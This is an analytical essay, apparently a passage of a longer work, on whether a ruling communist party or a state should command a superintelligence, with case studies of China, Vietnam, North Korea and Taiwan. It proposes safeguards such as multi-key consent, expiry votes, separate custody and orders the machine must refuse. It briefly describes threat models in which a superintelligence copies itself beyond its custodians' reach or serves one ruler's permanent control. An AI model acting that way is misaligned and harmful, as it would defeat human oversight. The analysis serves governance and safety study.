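A party that expects to rule for decades may also take more care over distant risks. In September 2026 Vietnam's leader, To Lam, said that a national vision to 2130 required thinking beyond a single term of office (Viet Nam News, *Top leader says leadership vision for Việt Nam's next century must renew*, 2026). China's approach to AI has been largely consistent since 2018, according to ChinaTalk.

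A ruling party that expects to stay in power could have more reason than an elected government to prevent later disasters. Suppose a government can test a superintelligence thoroughly at a cost of 10, or skip the tests and accept a 30 per cent chance of a disaster costing 100 in ten years' time. Suppose also that rulers care only about disasters that happen while they are in office. An elected government with a 25 per cent chance of still governing then would put the expected cost of the disaster at 7.5 and skip the tests. A party with a 90 per cent chance would put it at 27 and run them.

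The example treats the party as one person with a very long life. The people who decide may not look that far ahead, especially a leader in his seventies who has named no heir. Consistency can also prolong a mistake. China limited most couples to one child from 1980 until the end of 2015, and its population is now shrinking and ageing. Elected governments also keep bad policies for decades, so the one-child policy doesn't prove that they plan better. The long view is probably a real advantage when a party feels safe, but a much smaller one when its leader fears removal and has reason to gamble.

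Officials can add that a party outlives its leaders. Its files, members and procedures remain when a general secretary dies, whereas a machine that obeyed only him would have no commander. The Chinese party survived Mao's death and the fall of two general secretaries in the 1980s. This is a good argument for giving command to the party's organs, but China has given final authority over its army to a single official, the chairman. Public offices can also outlast a party, as those guarding Soviet nuclear weapons did in 1991.

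### One project and a record of change

If three companies are racing to build a superintelligence and each is a month ahead of the next, the leader loses its place by spending two extra months on safety tests. A single national project could stop without losing to a domestic rival. In February 2026 Xi told entrepreneurs, researchers and officials that China must make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to the Greek news site Enikos, citing a New York Times report. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

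China does not have a single project, however. When Xi addressed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, he praised the country's system for mobilising national resources but also wanted innovation "led by enterprises", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In DigiChina's *Forum*, the researcher Kristy Loke describes this policy as a balance between strong government support and the market. In October 2026 the party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines with 19 measures, some meant to discourage speculative or duplicative investment, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. The party had therefore probably not ended duplication by then.

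The party could still merge its companies' projects if it thought the danger was great enough, and could probably do so faster than the American government, which VOA describes as relying more on voluntary commitments. A merger would not end the race with the United States. It would also remove the protection that Forethought sees in buying from several independent suppliers, because a leader who wanted sole command would need to capture only one laboratory.

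The hardest argument for party command to dismiss is the Chinese Communist Party's record of adaptation. Within about two years of Mao's death, it had begun to replace much of the planned economy, and Vietnam's party started similar reforms in 1986. Both parties kept power while changing policies that their founders had treated as essential. A critic could object that China's reforms had to wait for Mao to die, and that he had dismissed Peng Dehuai in 1959 for criticizing the Great Leap Forward. But the party has also changed course under a living leader, abandoning most of its strict Covid controls within days in December 2022, after protests in several cities and heavy economic losses.

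These changes occurred while leaders still depended on other people. In 2022 the controls required millions of officials, guards and medical workers to enforce them, and many citizens were tired of obeying. If a superintelligence could enforce a lockdown with far fewer people and stop protests before they began, the party would have less reason to change its policy. Its past flexibility is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with such a machine.

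### Nobody outside to judge

Under party command, no court, electorate or independent legislature can remove the commander. The party investigates its own leaders, decides whether they broke its rules and chooses the punishment. An unusually open example came from Vietnam in 2012, when members of the National Assembly called on the prime minister, Nguyen Tan Dung, to resign after a series of scandals. He argued that only the party could let him go, according to Le Nguyen Duy Hau (2023).

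A party can correct errors without outsiders if its members are willing to report them, but it has no one who gains by exposing a mistake that all the leaders share. An opposition party can win office by showing that a government's superintelligence gave bad advice, whereas a Central Committee member who showed the same thing would embarrass the colleagues who had approved the system and might be charged with disloyalty.

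Moral and political change would probably slow down too. Campaigns against slavery and for women's right to vote began with small groups that many powerful people disliked, and took decades to win wide support. A superintelligence that protected party doctrine could find such groups when they had only a dozen members. Defenders of the party can point out that it has sometimes been ahead of public opinion. China's 1950 marriage law, for example, banned concubinage and child betrothal, both long-established customs. But the law succeeded because the leaders already wanted it. Under party command, a moral idea that the leaders reject has no other way to become law, even if most people would accept it after hearing the arguments.

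### Would a party-led future be much worse?

People who write about AI often assume that the world would be better off if the American government, rather than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), controlled the most advanced systems. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a discussion on LessWrong, began when someone who was neither American nor Chinese asked for a justification of this assumption. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. Most participants were not specialists on China, so the discussion is useful for its arguments but not as evidence about either government.

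Those who preferred an American future based their case mainly on its institutions. One pointed out that censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project, and that American courts, voters and journalists might stop an attempt to seize power. Another argued that elections would give the public several chances to change direction before anyone settled the long-term future. If AI destroyed most people's livelihoods, American politics might change very quickly.

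Others doubted that the difference was so large. One said leading AI companies publish little in either country. Another expected the Chinese party to share the wealth from AI more equally, since American workers had gained so little from decades of growth. The reply was that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give money to consumers. One participant thought both governments would take over AI projects as these became powerful, so the good intentions of American researchers would make little difference. Another thought a superintelligence would be so much stronger than people that existing political systems would differ only by "trivial reorderings of power relations".

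This last point is persuasive if the superintelligence pursues its own goals. If it is obedient, the political system determines whose goals it pursues, and it matters a great deal whether it has one commander or several.

One defence of China's system was that it has its own checks. On this view, an unpopular American leader loses an election, while the Chinese masses force the party back on course when its leader becomes a dictator. The defence drew on the old doctrine that an oppressive emperor loses the mandate of heaven, which entitles his subjects to revolt. But an obedient superintelligence would weaken this check more than any other, because it could make a revolt hopeless. Elections also depend on somebody enforcing the result, but they do not require the public to defeat the government by force.

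Some writers on AI add that a party with a superintelligence might repress less than it does today, because rulers silence critics for fear of losing power. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the party, it could tolerate complaints and use small drones to stop the few people who turned violent.

History gives little support to the hope that a ruling party would repress less if its power were secure. Stalin had beaten all his main rivals by the end of the 1920s, yet in 1937 and 1938 his police executed about 680,000 people. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution after 17 years in power. From 2017 the Chinese authorities detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. They cited earlier terrorist attacks, but no movement there came close to threatening the party's rule. Soviet repression eased after Stalin's death in 1953, when the leaders were less secure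 than he had been and each had reason to fear that a revived terror would reach him.

A superintelligence might make a ruler safer than any of those rulers were, so the argument could still be right. But it would also reduce the resources needed for repression. Suppose silencing a critic gives a nervous party 10 units of benefit and takes 5 units of resources. Once the party is safe, the benefit might fall to 1, but if a machine can do it with 0.1 units of resources, the party still gains by silencing him. Being left alone would also benefit the critic less, because nothing he said could help change the government.

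State command can also become one person's rule, which is the best reply to those who prefer an American future. German soldiers swore loyalty to their country's constitution until December 1933. In August 1934 they swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. He had become chancellor lawfully, and the army leadership changed the oath without a coup. Engineers could likewise change a machine's loyalty without a coup, and they would not need to assemble soldiers to swear a new oath.

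State command is therefore safer than party command only while people outside the executive can still block an order. They may eventually lose that power, and under party command they lack it from the start. A superintelligence commanded by the Chinese party would probably be more likely to lead to one person's permanent rule than one commanded by an American government bound by courts and elections. How much more likely depends on whether those courts and elections would still work once the American president had an obedient superintelligence.

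### Vietnam, North Korea and Taiwan

Party command also varies between parties. Vietnam's communist party claims "absolute, direct and comprehensive leadership" of the army and controls it through a Central Military Commission and political commissars (Le Hong Hiep, 2021). Vietnamese officials, like China's, denounce the idea of a national army. Yet Vietnam's Central Committee has had far more power over party leaders than China's has. In 2001 it rejected the Politburo's candidate for general secretary, according to *Diverging Reform in Elite Communist Political Institutions*. One former prime minister compared the committee to a legislature and the Politburo to an executive that carries out its decisions.

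The Central Committee protected Nguyen Tan Dung as well. In October 2012 the Politburo apparently voted to remove or severely discipline him over economic mismanagement, according to New Mandala's *Nguyen Phu Trong*, but he had filled the committee with allies and kept his post. Thayer (2014), in *Vietnam in 2013*, describes the committee asserting itself the following year at the general secretary's expense. Dung's survival shows that a strong committee can shield a leader who has done badly, but also that the general secretary could not impose his choice. Malesky, in *Institutions and inequality in single-party regimes*, finds that Vietnam's institutions limit executive decisions more than China's do and require broader coalitions. He argues that this gives Vietnam's leaders a stronger motive to share money with poorer provinces.

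Vietnam has since moved closer to China's model. In 2021 three different men served as general secretary, president and prime minister, and all three sat on the military commission's standing committee, according to VTV's *25 officials selected for Central Military Commission* (2021). On 7 April 2026 the National Assembly unanimously elected To Lam, the general secretary, as president too. VietNamNet's *Top leader presents retirement decisions to senior officials* (2026) shows he still held both posts in late November. He also heads the current military commission, which has 28 members and a nine-member standing board, according to People's Army Newspaper's *Top leader chairs conference announcing personnel appointments*.

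Analysts expect faster decisions and more risk now that To Lam is both Vietnam's Communist Party chief and its president. Nguyen Khac Giang of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore warned that "concentration of power can move faster than institutional reform", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vietnam elects Communist Party chief as president, echoing China's power structure* (2026). Alexander Vuving, a scholar of Asian security, said that old assumptions about Vietnam's collective leadership were no longer valid, according to AsiaOne's *Vietnam's top leader To Lam consolidates power, gets China-style mandate*. To Lam had briefly held both posts in 2024 before giving up the presidency to a general. AsiaOne reports that he often acted as if he were still president, so separating the offices evidently did not guarantee separate power.

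In 2021, army officers held 23 of the 180 full seats on the Central Committee of Vietnam's Communist Party, more than any other bloc. These officers obey the party, but they also help to choose its leaders. If a superintelligence took over their work, the party would have less reason to give them seats, and the committee could lose some of its most confident members.

North Korea's arrangements look similar on paper. Its ruling party has a Central Military Commission under the Central Committee, chaired by the general secretary. In practice, one family has ruled since the state's foundation in 1948, and the current leader, Kim Jong Un, inherited command from his father. A law of September 2022 gives him all decisive powers over nuclear weapons and orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law refers to Kim by his state office, not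 his party post, so formal state command is compatible with personal rule. The strike provision resembles lasting instructions to a superintelligence, because it could take effect when nobody was left to cancel it.

Taiwan is the clearest case of a party army that became a state army. The Kuomintang, China's nationalist party, built its army in the 1920s with help from Soviet advisers and adopted their system of political officers. It brought the army to Taiwan after losing the civil war in 1949. The 1947 constitution already required the armed forces to stand above party, but this had little effect during four decades of one-party rule. The party ended martial law in 1987, and voters first elected the president directly in 1996. In early 2000 the legislature passed laws that required the forces to be politically neutral and put the general staff under the defence minister. That March an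 opposition candidate won the presidency, and the chief of the general staff publicly pledged the army's loyalty to him.

The Kuomintang survived losing control of the army and won back the presidency in 2008, which counts against Xi's claim that a party must control the military to survive. But Taiwan first had to stop being a one-party state, and its officers had more than a decade to get used to the idea that another party might govern. Engineers could transfer command of a superintelligence from the party to the state in a single update if the party's leaders ordered it, but nobody could force those leaders to give the order.

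### Safeguards that leave the party in power

A ruling party that rejected Taiwan's path could still limit its leader's command of a superintelligence. The table lists five safeguards that would let the party keep its monopoly on power. Its entries are inferences.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | Who could enforce it once the machine obeys the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of several bodies | Major orders that the leader gives alone | The machine, if it checks every approval |
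| Central Committee veto | Command without the committee's support | The machine, if the leader's authority lapses without a vote |
| Separate custody of the model and the computers | Use of the machine after a custodian objects | Engineers and guards, for as long as the machine cannot stop them |
| Fixed terms | Indefinite command by one person | The machine, if it rejects his credentials after a set date |
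| Orders the machine must refuse | Specific abuses, such as detaining committee members | The machine, if he cannot have it retrained |

Four of the five safeguards depend on the superintelligence to enforce them. If it already obeys the leader unconditionally, those four have no force, and only custody, which people enforce, remains. A party that wanted the other four would have to build them in before giving anyone command, so that the superintelligence obeyed the leader only within limits.

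Requiring several bodies to consent works as the two-faction game suggested, but in Vietnam one person has recently come to hold more than one of the top offices. Suppose the party in 2021 had given one key each to the general secretary, the president and the prime minister, and required any two of them to approve a major order. By April 2026 To Lam would have held two keys and could have approved major orders alone. The rule would have to require two people as well as two offices, and the machine would have to reject a second key from the same person. A leader could still give the other keys to his protégés, so some key-holders would have to be chosen by an electorate he did not control.

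The Central Committee is the obvious body to vote on the leader's authority over the superintelligence, but a veto is of little use if he can avoid convening the committee. An expiry rule would work better. His authority could lapse every six months unless a majority of the committee (103 of its 205 members in China) voted to renew it, so he would have to call a meeting to keep it. The lapse could apply only to new orders involving force, surveillance of party members or changes to the machine, so that it would not shut down hospitals and power stations.

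Members would have to vote on paper, in secret, and count the ballots by hand. Even then, the leader could use the superintelligence to predict most of their votes and pressure the doubtful members beforehand. Vietnam's Central Committee defied the Politburo when committee members had the support of the provinces, ministries and regiments they led. A committee whose members had lost those positions to a machine would be much easier to frighten, whatever the voting rules.

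Dividing the model and the computers between organisations, as a party might do to restrain its engineers, would also give some people the physical power to refuse the leader's orders. Vietnam already keeps its police outside the army's chain of command. Its Politburo appoints a separate 29-member party committee for public security, headed by the minister. In China, several AI companies have their own data centres and would offer a natural division, which is one more reason to doubt the case for a single project. Custodians who object would have to cut off the machine before the leader orders it to stop them and before it copies itself to computers they do not control. They could do this if the system were confined to a few buildings, but almost certainly not if it also ran the army and the police.

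Fixed terms are the easiest safeguard to understand, but also the easiest to waive. China removed its presidential term limit in 2018. Vietnam's party rules limited a general secretary to two terms, but in 2021 the party gave Nguyen Phu Trong a third. If a leader's credentials for commanding the superintelligence expired on a known date, they would be harder to extend than a written limit, because someone would have to alter the machine rather than just grant an exception. A retiring leader could still rule through a loyal successor, much as Deng Xiaoping ruled without holding the top post, but the successor would hold the credentials and might stop cooperating.

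A list of orders that the machine must refuse would not depend on anyone having the courage to object. Each item would have to be narrow enough to check, such as a ban on detaining any member of the Central Committee unless the committee had voted for it. The most useful items would protect the other safeguards by forbidding the machine to forge a vote, obstruct a custodian or help anyone rewrite the list. A leader could look for gaps, for instance by ordering the machine to "protect" a rival in a locked house, so the list would have to cover an order's effects as well as its wording. The list would protect party members much better than ordinary citizens, unless the party chose to include citizens in it.

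Whoever controls the machine's updates could remove all of these safeguards. The machine should therefore accept a change to its limits only with the consent of the bodies that the limits protect, and only after a delay of perhaps several months, so that members could learn about the change and object. The delay would also slow the repair of real faults, which a party at war might not accept. The rule could exempt ordinary repairs, but engineers would then have to convince the custodians that a repair was ordinary.

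Foreign governments might be the only enforcers a dominant leader could not appoint or dismiss. A rival power has reason to worry about a superintelligence that one man can direct, and it could demand to inspect the update controls in exchange for letting its own be inspected. Party leaders would probably call this interference, but they might accept it from a rival they could not defeat. Some of the leader's colleagues might privately welcome it.
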